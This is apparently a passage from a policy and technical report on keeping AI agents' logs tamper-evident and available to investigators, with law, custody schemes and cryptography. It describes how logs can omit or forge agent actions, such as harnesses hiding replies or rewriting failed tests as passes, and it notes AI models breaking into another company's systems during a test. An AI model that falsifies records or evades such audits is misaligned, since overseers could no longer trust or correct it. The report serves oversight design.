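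OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention, under which, with some exceptions, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that a full investigation may be impossible under such an arrangement, though it suggests that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. Threshold custody would conflict with these agreements. If the developer sent every batch to seven outside organisations, the customer would consider the promise broken, even if the developer erased its own copy. These customers would have to stay outside the scheme or accept some form of sealed storage.

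### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed logging duties, though most do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in regulated products and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing. An agent that deletes a retailer's test data would probably not count as high-risk, but the Act's rules are still a useful guide to what a legislature thinks logs are for.

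*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It mostly defines the log's contents by their purpose, which is to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. It sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, where the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the log must include reasoning traces.

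*Article 19* of the EU AI Act (Mishcon de Reya) requires the provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. *Article 26* (European Commission) places a similar six-month duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *Article 21* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets an authority obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and the authority must then treat them as confidential.

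The provider must keep logs and grant access to them only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This limit is sensible when a customer runs the software on its own machines, since the provider may never see those logs. But a provider might also avoid the duties by designing its system so that it does not control the logs. A developer that sent its logs to custodians and kept a copy would still control that copy. If it kept no copy and could not open the custodians' copies alone, it might argue that the logs were no longer under its control. Article 21 gives the authority no right to ask a custodian instead, so a custody scheme would have to bind the custodians separately, by law or by contract, to answer the authority's requests.

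None of these logging duties applies yet. The legislature postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

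The duty to report incidents took effect earlier, on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act's reporting duty therefore applies for sixteen months before the logging duties that would support it. It is unclear how much the reporting duty achieves in that time, because it covers only high-risk systems and the main rules for those systems have not started either.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days to file the report, counted from when it (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete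 it later. If the rule covered the retailer's agent, the investigator could arrive after a week and find that the developer had lawfully not yet reported anything.

After the report, the provider itself investigates. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This notice requirement is the closest Article 73 comes to protecting evidence, but it covers only changes made to the AI system during an investigation, and the provider does not need the authorities' permission to make them. The article does not require the provider to attach the logs to its report or deposit a copy elsewhere.

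Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use, to report serious incidents too. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes, asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. The paper objects that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. The phrase "as far as it is reconstructable" also favours developers with sparse logs, since they can reconstruct less and so have less to report.

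### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The public has no right to see the report under the state's public records law.

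SB 53 requires a developer that redacts the safety documents it must publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. This covers documents such as the company's safety framework, but the law sets no equivalent period for deployment logs. The reporting duty would almost certainly not cover the deleted order database either, because the definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers to escape control.

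New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to file a report. A shorter deadline leaves them less time to make their account look better, and perhaps less time to discard evidence. But officials still receive only the developer's description of its own records.

### What federal prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programmes in decisions such as whether to charge a company after misconduct. The department calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for all AI.

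Under one of the memo's six principles, Attorney General Todd Blanche wants prosecutors to examine whether a company's records are good enough to reconstruct what an AI system did, along with the instructions, warnings and decisions of the people around it, as Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The suggested questions include whether independent personnel can rebuild an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also ask whether zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

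These questions fit the retailer's case better than most of the European rules do, because they cover ordinary business software and apply to the retailer as well as the developer. An investigator trying to find out who knew about the safety filter's override would want the warnings and decisions that Blanche lists, many of which would be in emails or settings histories rather than the agent's log.

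However, the memo has much less force than a logging law. It lets companies choose their own tests and record-keeping methods, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. It creates no new legal obligations, so it gives nobody a new right to demand a log. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and a prosecutor might never take an interest in an accidental deletion. The guidance instead gives companies an incentive to keep better records, since a prosecutor may one day ask about them, and a company that finds and reports a problem promptly may get credit for it.

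The strength of that incentive depends on what the logs would show. Good records help a company whose staff behaved well, but a company that suspects its staff did not may prefer to defend a short retention period on privacy grounds, and prosecutors would have to weigh that defense case by case. The memo does not require outside custodians, but they could make the company's answer more convincing, because an independent person could reconstruct the agent's actions from copies that the company had no chance to select.

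### The White House accord and outside auditors

Blanche's memo also refers companies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. As Smalley describes it, the accord calls for rigorous internal controls, so that companies know their technology is working as planned and can find and fix problems quickly. When the Department of Justice announced the memo, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, encouraged companies to welcome independent testing.

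An outside auditor could narrow the gap between a developer's records and what the public knows about them, depending largely on the terms of the audit. An auditor who visits once a year and reads a sample on the developer's screen can report whether the company has a logging system. To help the retailer's investigator, the auditor would need a copy of that night's log, or at least a right to retrieve it after the developer became unwilling to share it. Hiring an auditor would not automatically provide either, and the accord's commitments are voluntary.

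### When the company that holds the logs is for sale

A developer's promises about its records may also outlast the developer. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, went bankrupt in 2026 holding many intimate conversations. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. In late October the Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms.

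When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them that nobody would share them without permission. Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if it was sold. The bankruptcy office called the policy ambiguous and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. A policy analyst whom Smalley interviewed said that a buyer would have to honour the existing policy at first, but could change its practices with users' consent, perhaps by offering them something in return.

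The conversations may be evidence as well as an asset. At least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or mental health harms that they attribute to its chatbots. A sale could transfer relevant chats to a company that had no part in those events and wants the data for another purpose. If the court blocked the sale to protect users, somebody would still have to decide who keeps the chats, who pays for storage and when to erase them. Courts can order a company to preserve evidence in a lawsuit, but this does little to help someone who has not yet discovered the harm or filed a claim.

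Copies held by outside custodians would survive the developer's bankruptcy if someone had paid for the storage in advance. They would also survive a privacy ruling that ordered the developer to delete its own copy, and many users would consider that survival a defect. A custody agreement would therefore have to settle, while the developer is still solvent, what happens to the records when the developer is sold or closes.

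### What the investigator can demand

Suppose the retailer's investigator works for a European authority, the logging rules are in force and the agent counts as high-risk. If she makes a reasoned request, the developer must give her the logs under its control. If it sends nothing and blames a failed disk, she can investigate whether it broke the six-month rule and perhaps have it fined. An authority with inspection powers could also search the developer's servers. Neither a fine nor a search would recover entry 2 if the developer had not kept it.

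If she works for the retailer or its insurer, these laws mostly give the rights to somebody else. She can rely on the retailer's contract with the developer, or the retailer can sue and ask for the log in court, as the newspapers did with OpenAI's conversation data. A judge may take months to rule on what the developer has to produce, and until then the log, if it still exists, stays on the servers of the company she is investigating.

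## Completeness: records that never reach the custodians

Suppose the seven custodians had existed that night. The investigator asks them for the 3:00 batch and gets it within the hour, with a certificate carrying six signatures. She recomputes the Merkle root, and it matches. But the batch has only two entries for the minute she is investigating: at 2:13:50 the agent proposes to delete "orders", and at 2:14:02 the command runs. The developer's system dropped the filter's warning before it sent the batch, and the custodians honestly signed for what they received.

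### What a certificate covers

Integrity means that nobody has changed a record since a given time. Availability means that people entitled to the record can get it. Completeness means that every event that belongs in the record is there. Hashes protect integrity, and a committee adds availability, but both start from a batch that the developer has already put together. Raising the signing threshold does not ensure completeness, because honest custodians would sign a batch that left out the deletion, however many must sign.

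A log can also include every event but record too little detail about each. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the record, from fidelity, whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. For example, if a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query, the action is covered, but nobody can reconstruct it from the log.

Custody does make omission harder in one respect. The developer has only the 46 minutes between the deletion and the 3:00 batch to notice the problem and edit the log. After that, the developer can't keep the deletion from the custodians unless the recorder was already omitting such events.

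Recorders do make such omissions, sometimes unintentionally. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined the records kept by harnesses, the code that runs tools for a model and writes down what happened. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. The records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked tool calls for this or one similar reason, and all of them looked orderly.

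Dai and colleagues also made a different harness write false records while keeping a hash chain over them. The harness left out a model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger that logged the traffic between harness and model from outside revealed the false record each time. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

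### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the general argument with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. To make this claim checkable, they narrow it to say that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had already granted a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

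The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the email gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra one by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures can't show which of these happened, and without the gateway's records nobody would have known that an email was missing from the log.

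The proof compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with permission. In the other, it also sends c without permission and leaves c out of its log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict on both. Ruling that the claim holds or that it fails would be wrong in one of the versions, so the auditor can only call it undecidable. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the submitted entries, including a certificate from seven custodians, don't help because they are also the same in both versions.

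Disproving the claim is much easier, because it takes only one email that the gateway delivered and that a complete list of permissions does not cover. The custodians' copy could therefore help the investigator show that the developer broke a rule, but it could not by itself prove that the developer kept every rule.

The argument makes assumptions that are generous for a case like the retailer's. It assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, although Dai and colleagues' altered harness did both. It also assumes that the independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. In the example, these writers are other teams at the same firm. Treating them as independent is reasonable if one careless team is suspected. If the whole company would prefer the investigator to find nothing, another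 department's log is not independent enough, and she needs one from the retailer or another outsider.

### Numbered entries and empty entries

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number every entry. If custodians receive entries 1 and 3, they know that 2 is missing. But if the developer drops the filter's warning before assigning the numbers, the custodians receive entries 1 and 2 and can't tell from the numbers that anything was left out.

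Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how such counters fail by deleting log lines from recorded agent sessions in simulation and using the surviving numbers to estimate how many actions had taken place. The 95% interval contained the true total in about 94% of trials when lines disappeared one at a time, in none when twelve consecutive actions disappeared together, and in 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers.

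The developer's system could send a batch every hour, even when the agent has done nothing. An empty batch would contain a signed statement that there were no events. A missing batch would then need an explanation, and a developer that hid an incident behind an empty batch would have signed a false statement. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a related safeguard for accidental losses. When the system fails to store a record that a reviewer would need, it writes a signed gap record stating what kind of record was lost, how many were lost and why. This helps when a crash causes the loss, but a developer that wants to hide something is unlikely to write a gap record.

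### Records from the other side of the action

The deletion command went to the retailer's database server, which the developer does not control. Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt. The receipt contains the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create and fills less than half a kilobyte.

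The investigator could use such a receipt to check the developer's version of the command by its hash. But the receipt, like the database server's own records, would not reveal the missing filter warning.

Figuera also acknowledges that an agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts, and that a service that colludes with the operator can sign false ones. The public log might return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would still verify. Among other remedies, Figuera suggests sending every receipt to several independent logs, which would all have to collude to hide it. Seven custodians could run these logs well, and this may be a better use of them than storing only what the developer submits. The larger obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026 for that reason. Receipts also do little when a developer's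 agent works on the developer's own servers, since the company under investigation then owns the receiving service.

Other outsiders keep records for their own purposes. A cloud provider may log network connections, and a customer's bill may show how many requests the developer charged for. If the bill covers 900 requests and the log contains 850, somebody has to explain the other 50. These records lack detail (a connection log seldom contains the command), but the developer cannot quietly edit them. The retailer is also an outsider, as was Hugging Face when OpenAI models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) recounts that incident.

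Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and each one matched their ledger byte for byte. This match is strong evidence when one company provides the model and another runs the agent. The retailer's developer may do both, in which case the provider's copy is not independent evidence. A record of model traffic can also contain false results. In 14 runs, they set the harness to rewrite any failed test as a pass before the model saw it. Eleven of those runs had a failure to rewrite, and the false result went into the ledger. A separate log of the processes on the machine exposed the change in all 11.

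Comparing incomplete logs can give an estimate of how many actions all of them missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated samples. Suppose the developer's log has 80 actions, the cloud provider's has 60, and 48 appear in both. The developer's log therefore has 80% of the actions in the provider's log. If it also has 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92, so about eight are in neither.

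Theodoro tested a version of this on a live system whose logging components he repeatedly killed and restarted. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs he analysed, after he set aside 23 for data problems. Without a record of the environment's state afterwards, it did so in only 10. The method assumes that losses do not depend on what the action was. When he simulated a fifth more loss on operations that the end state could not show, the range contained the true number in only 19% of trials, and the output contained no warning. A developer that removes embarrassing entries creates this kind of loss, so the estimate is better suited to checking for sloppy logging than for concealment. It also provides only a number, so it cannot supply a particular entry that an investigator wants.

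### A gate that waits for the record

A gate blocks a step until a record of it exists. The delay is worth accepting because, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains, a system that responds before storing the record cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash. In Beshane's tests on one computer, waiting for the disk raised the typical response time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

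Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a gate between an agent and its tools that decides whether each tool call may run and writes the decision to a hash chain in a database before answering. If the gate cannot write, it gives no decision, and an agent set to "fail closed" does not make the call. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected parts of the system in 13 ways over 70 runs and about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the chain. When Shaw switched the database to a faster setting that confirms a write before it is safely on disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, though every chain still passed verification.

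The gate's log records only the gate's decisions, and a call it allowed may never have run. In the main runs, 4,548 answers arrived after the two seconds that a client normally waits. A fail-closed client would have given up on those calls, even if the log shows them as allowed. The investigator would still need the database server's record to show that the deletion ran.

Distance can make a gate very slow. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip between the gate and its database, the rate fell to about one decision per second, while clients were requesting 30. Round trips to custodians on several continents would add about the same delay. However, Shaw's gate makes four round trips per record and handles one record at a time for each customer. A gate that sent each record to all seven custodians at once and waited for six signatures would need only one round trip. The gate could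 also check only dangerous commands, such as deletions and payments, and leave the rest to the hourly batch.

Shaw assumes that whoever runs the gate is honest and that every call goes through the gate. In the retailer's case, the developer runs the gate and could switch it off.

### CORDE step by step

CORDE, the system from Shiina and colleagues that records data before it leaves a sealed environment, takes this choice away from the operator, provided that the hardware is sound. The sealed environment is a part of the computer that its owner cannot look into or alter. Applied to the retailer's agent, CORDE would work like this:

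1. Before sending any data, the retailer's software checks a report signed by the hardware. The report shows which program is running in the sealed environment and which log that program writes to, identified by the log's public key.
2. Inside, the agent decides to send a command to the database. The program holds the command back, because it derives from the retailer's data.
3. The program sends the log a declaration containing the exact command, the recipient, the reason and the user concerned.
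4. The log, which runs in a sealed environment of its own, gives the declaration the next number in the retailer's sequence. It confirms only when the entry has become a permanent part of its history.
5. The program releases the command, once, to the declared recipient.
6. Later the retailer asks for its records and includes a fresh random number in the request. The log signs that number together with the number of the latest entry, say 57. If any entry from 1 to 57 is missing, the retailer knows that the answer is incomplete.

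The random number in the last step prevents the provider from replaying an old answer that ended at entry 40.

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated shopping, music and other apps. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44%. A task needed about 19 declarations, each taking about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 tool requests that reached the outside server matched a declaration. When the researchers made the log fail on purpose, the corresponding requests did not go out.

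In exchange, users have to trust the chip makers and whoever reviewed the code. Shiina and colleagues leave out attacks that infer secrets from timing, and they assume the operator cannot copy or roll back the log's state inside the hardware. A developer that keeps the machines in its own building has more opportunity to try these attacks than most attackers do.

CORDE lets users detect missing entries but gives them no way to make the provider produce them, whereas custodians can produce the records they hold but cannot tell whether any are missing. A system combining the two could delay each command until six custodians had signed for its declaration. If collecting the signatures took 200 milliseconds per declaration, about 19 declarations would add less than four seconds, or about 2.4%, to a task of two and a half minutes.

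This would still not preserve the filter's warning, because CORDE declares only what leaves the sealed environment, and the warning stays inside. The log would contain the deletion command, its recipient and a stated reason. It would not show the setting that let the command through unless the designers also required every declaration to include the filter's verdict.

### Who could refuse an uncertified action

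On AnyTrust, a contract on Ethereum and the chain's own software refuse uncertified batches, so those batches have no effect. For AI agents, some other party would have to refuse anything uncertified.

A cloud provider could block traffic leaving the developer's machines without a certificate. The provider controls the network and can act within milliseconds. But the developer is its customer, perhaps a very large one. A developer with its own data centres also has no outside provider to do this.

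Secure hardware could release the key to a model's weights only to software that includes the gate. Nobody would have to monitor each action, and the developer could not remove the gate without losing access to that copy of the model. But because the developer trained the model, it could keep an unprotected copy on other machines, and hardware that shows one system follows the rule cannot rule out such copies.

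A regulator could make certificates a condition of a licence. In most versions, the regulator learns of a violation afterwards, so the condition deters violations rather than blocking them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster approach, in which an independent registry ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person and to machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates as the agent acts. A requirement for six custodian signatures could be one of those terms. The paper lists agents outside the framework as one of the proposal's limits and empirical validation as an open question.

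An insurer could decline to pay for damage from uncertified actions. This needs no new law, and the insurer has its own reasons to want the log. But this would affect only developers that need insurance, and the largest may be able to cover their own losses.

The receiving party may be the closest match to AnyTrust's contract. The retailer's database could reject any deletion without a valid certificate, and the retailer would have strong reason to set this up. The weak point is that a password could open the database by another route and bypass the check. Kainan and Hershman put a similar check where a company merges or deploys code that an agent wrote, and code without a record fails it. This check suits code particularly well because a change has no effect until somebody deploys it.

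### When custodians do not sign

With K = 6, two absent custodians block a certificate, and the developer cannot fall back on publishing the batch as AnyTrust does.

If the rule is to halt, the agent stops until enough custodians return. Suppose each custodian is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least two of the seven would be down, halting the agent, for about 18 hours a year. With K = 5, the agent would halt only when at least three were down, or about 18 minutes a year. A shared software fault could make both figures much higher.

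The agent could instead keep running while the developer queues its logs for later signature. By default, Shaw's system lets a call that gets no decision go ahead and leaves a gap marker on disk, so a company that wants the strict behaviour has to choose it. For the retailer's agent, a sensible compromise would be to allow reads but hold back deletions. The developer could also publish the hash of each queued batch immediately, so that later edits would be detectable.

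A developer could abuse this rule by claiming that custodians had failed to answer when it had never contacted them. To guard against this, custodians could sign their refusals, and an outsider could regularly test their servers. The queue would also need a deadline, perhaps a day, after which the agent stops.

Depositing the queued logs with a court would put them beyond the developer's control without making them public. A court has no stake in the developer's business and would be hard to pressure. But courts usually accept sealed documents as part of a case, and there would be no case yet when the logs need to be deposited. Few courts could accept large encrypted files every hour, and a law would probably have to designate an office to receive them. The volume might be manageable, though, since deposits would be necessary only when custodians fail.

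### Cut-off endings

A hash chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, because every remaining link is intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that anyone who holds one of the deleted entries can detect the loss. The custodians hold the root from 2:00, so the developer cannot delete entries from before then undetected. Until 3:00, however, it can delete everything after 2:12 and submit a log in which the agent appears to stop acting at that point.

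If the developer's system sent a root every minute instead of every hour, this gap would shrink from 46 minutes to seconds, but the custodians would have to sign 60 times as often. They could still receive the data hourly. If they signed the root and the number of entries each minute, they could detect any entry missing from the hourly batch.

### Split views

The developer might also prepare two versions of the same hour's log, one with the filter's warning and one without, and obtain a certificate for each. It could then show one to its customer and the other to a regulator. On AnyTrust, the public chain determines which batch counts. The custodians need their own rule that they sign only one root for each hour, and only if it builds on the last root signed.

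How well this works depends on K. Two certificates with K signatures each, from the same N members, share at least 2K − N signers. With seven members and K = 6, they share at least 12 − 7 = 5. An honest custodian never signs both versions, so at least five custodians would have to be dishonest for both to be certified.

| Signatures needed | Signers that two certificates must share | Colluders it withstands, two versions of one hour | Colluders it withstands, a log that no honest member holds |
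|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 of 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With K = 4, one dishonest custodian is enough for two contradictory logs to be certified, although certifying a log that no honest member holds takes four dishonest custodians. The row for K = 5 is consistent with a standard result, cited in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), that a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f arbitrary failures, so seven members can tolerate two. K = 6 withstands more colluders, but only by requiring so many members that the system stops when two refuse.

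Outside witnesses can add protection without seeing the logs. Each witness stores only the last root it signed. When the developer presents a new root, the witness signs it after checking a short proof that the new log still contains the old one unchanged. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that this check is needed because a reader who hears only from the untrusted server cannot know what it showed to others. Its protocol requires so little storage, uptime and contact between witnesses that recruiting them should be easy, and it prevents split views rather than detecting them afterwards. The 2015 proposal describes a hypothetical group of more than 3,000 witnesses, of whom up to 1,000 could collude without being able to rewrite the log's history.

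The developer could also record its roots in a log that someone else runs. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a monitor that follows both logs and recomputes every root, so a second version shows up as a mismatch. The scheme gives no security if the operators of both logs collude.

Universities, newspapers or customers could be witnesses. They would make it very hard for the developer to present two different histories of the same night, but they could not give the investigator the log. They would also co-sign a history that omitted the filter's warning, just as the custodians did.

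## Confidentiality: keeping logs that custodians may not read

Members of a data availability committee hold full copies of data that anyone may read. If the seven custodians held the retailer's log in the same way, their staff could read the customers' orders, and so could anyone who broke into one of their servers. One honest custodian would be enough to release a readable log. But *CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system for leaving confidential data with a group of trustees, notes that copying the data to more custodians makes confidentiality worse, since any one of them may leak it.

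### What readable copies would expose

Many logs contain things that users would tell hardly anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The custodians would also be third-party organisations. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police and opponents in lawsuits can seek. If seven custodians each held a readable copy, police and opponents in lawsuits could approach whichever one was least likely to resist.

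Logs also contain trade secrets, such as system prompts and the rules of a safety filter. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems' reasoning traces, encrypts the traces partly because a rival could use them to train a copy of the model.

Some logs contain dangerous information. In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims and injured 27 people. In December, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that operational guidance for making weapons or explosives will stay sealed, an exception the plaintiffs had requested.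 A safety investigator may need such passages to find out what the model told the user, but nobody would want readable copies on seven servers.

### Sealed copies and a split key

The alternative is to give every custodian the whole log in encrypted form and split the key among them. For the retailer's 3:00 batch, it would work like this:

1. The developer's system picks a new random key, encrypts each entry and computes the Merkle root of the encrypted entries.
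2. It sends all seven custodians the same sealed batch, and sends each of them a different share of the key.
3. Each custodian checks the batch against the root, checks its share, stores both and signs.
4. When the investigator has permission to read the batch, at least t custodians send her their shares, encrypted so that only she can read them.
5. She recovers the key and decrypts the batch.

The custodians never see the orders. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues start from a similar design and find two weaknesses in it. The sender may deal invalid shares, so that nobody can recover the key. An outsider may also copy the sealed record and its shares into a new request that names her as the authorised reader, tricking the custodians into opening it for her. The researchers prevent this copying by cryptographically tying the shares to the original access rules.

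Dealing new shares every hour is also a lot of work. With threshold encryption, the custodians create a joint key pair only once. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a group of financial regulators. Each member picks a random curve, as in Shamir's scheme, and sends every other member one point on it. Each member then adds up the points it has received. The sums are shares of a private key that no single member has ever held, and anyone can encrypt to the matching public key.

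The developer would encrypt each batch's key with this public key. To open a batch, t custodians each compute a partial decryption of that batch's key, and the investigator combines the results. Nobody assembles the private key, so opening the 3:00 batch does not help her read the 4:00 one. *Thetacrypt* (2025) mentions several commercial products that already use threshold cryptography to manage cryptocurrency wallets.

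Setting t too high can make records unreadable by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which all three trustees had to cooperate to decrypt the result, and one lost his key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's announcement that it would rerun the election, with any two of the three keys enough to decrypt the result. A commenter on the post pointed out that two trustees could then collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

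### Proving that the shares are valid

When the developer deals the shares, the party under investigation decides whether anyone can open the log. Shamir's example split the key 12 among three holders by giving them the heights 17, 22 and 27 on a line, and any two holders could recover the key. Suppose the developer sends the third custodian 31 instead of 27. A share is only a number, so the custodian sees nothing wrong with it and signs. When the custodians later try to recover the key, the first and second get 12, the first and third get 10, and the second and third get 4. If the developer had sent all three unrelated numbers, probably no pair would get the right key. The developer could then blame the custodians for damaging their shares.

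Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check its share before signing. Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, cite a method by Feldman in which the dealer publishes commitments to the numbers that define the curve. In a toy version, the developer raises 16 to the power of the key and to the power of the slope, and publishes the remainders after division by 389. The key 12 gives 58, and the slope 5 gives 221. The custodian at position i, with share s, then checks that both sides of this equation leave the same remainder:

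16^s = 58 × 221^i

The check works because a correct share equals 12 + 5i, and multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents. For the third custodian, the right side leaves 175. The correct share, 27, also leaves 175, but 31 leaves 302, so the custodian refuses to sign and complains. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every power of 16 until one left 58, but nobody knows a practical way to find the key on today's computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

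A custodian could also complain falsely to make an honest developer look bad. In *MPC-EVM* (2025), a party accused of providing a bad share must reveal the values behind its commitment, and the others exclude it if it can't. *Pivot* (2026) adds that all honest parties must reach the same verdict on the dealer, and that the record of the dispute must not disclose too many valid shares. With t = 3, publishing two disputed shares would let any other custodian recover the key alone.

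These checks show that the shares fit one key, but not that the key opens the batch or that the batch contains the real log. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues assume that the sender encrypts the right data, because a cheated reader could prove the fraud by publishing the exchange. This is reasonable for a seller who wants more customers, but a developer that has to answer for a deleted database might prefer being caught with an unreadable batch to revealing the real log. Custodians could let an auditor open one batch in a hundred, chosen at random. The auditor would soon catch a developer that encrypted nonsense every night, but a developer that did it only for the 3:00 batch would have a 99% chance of passing.

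### How many colluders the scheme withstands

Splitting the key changes how much collusion the scheme can tolerate. Let a be the number of colluding custodians, N the total number of custodians, K the number of signatures on a certificate, and t the number of shares needed to open a record. The scheme must meet three conditions.

**Secrecy.** Any t custodians can together read the log, so the number of colluders, a, must be at most t − 1. The developer has already read the log, but colluders might work for someone else, such as the retailer's competitor.

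Opening a log takes at least *t* shares. The developer may have given none to the *N* − *K* custodians who did not sign, so the shares may have to come from the *K* who did. If *a* of these signers refuse to hand over their shares, *K* − *a* remain, so *a* can be at most *K* − *t*.

**Signing.** If a custodians refuse to sign, the other N − a must be enough for a certificate: a ≤ N − K.

Adding the three conditions cancels t and K:

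3a ≤ (t − 1) + (K − t) + (N − K) = N − 1

Seven custodians can therefore withstand at most two colluders on all three counts, whatever the thresholds. Withstanding three would take ten custodians. The table shows how much protection several settings for N = 7 give on each count.

| Setting | Colluders who still can't read the log | Signers who can refuse without preventing an opening | Custodians who can refuse without blocking a certificate |
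|---|---|---|---|
| t = 3, K = 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| t = 4, K = 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| t = 4, K = 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| t = 4, K = 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| t = 1, K = 6 (readable copies) | 0 | 5 | 1 |

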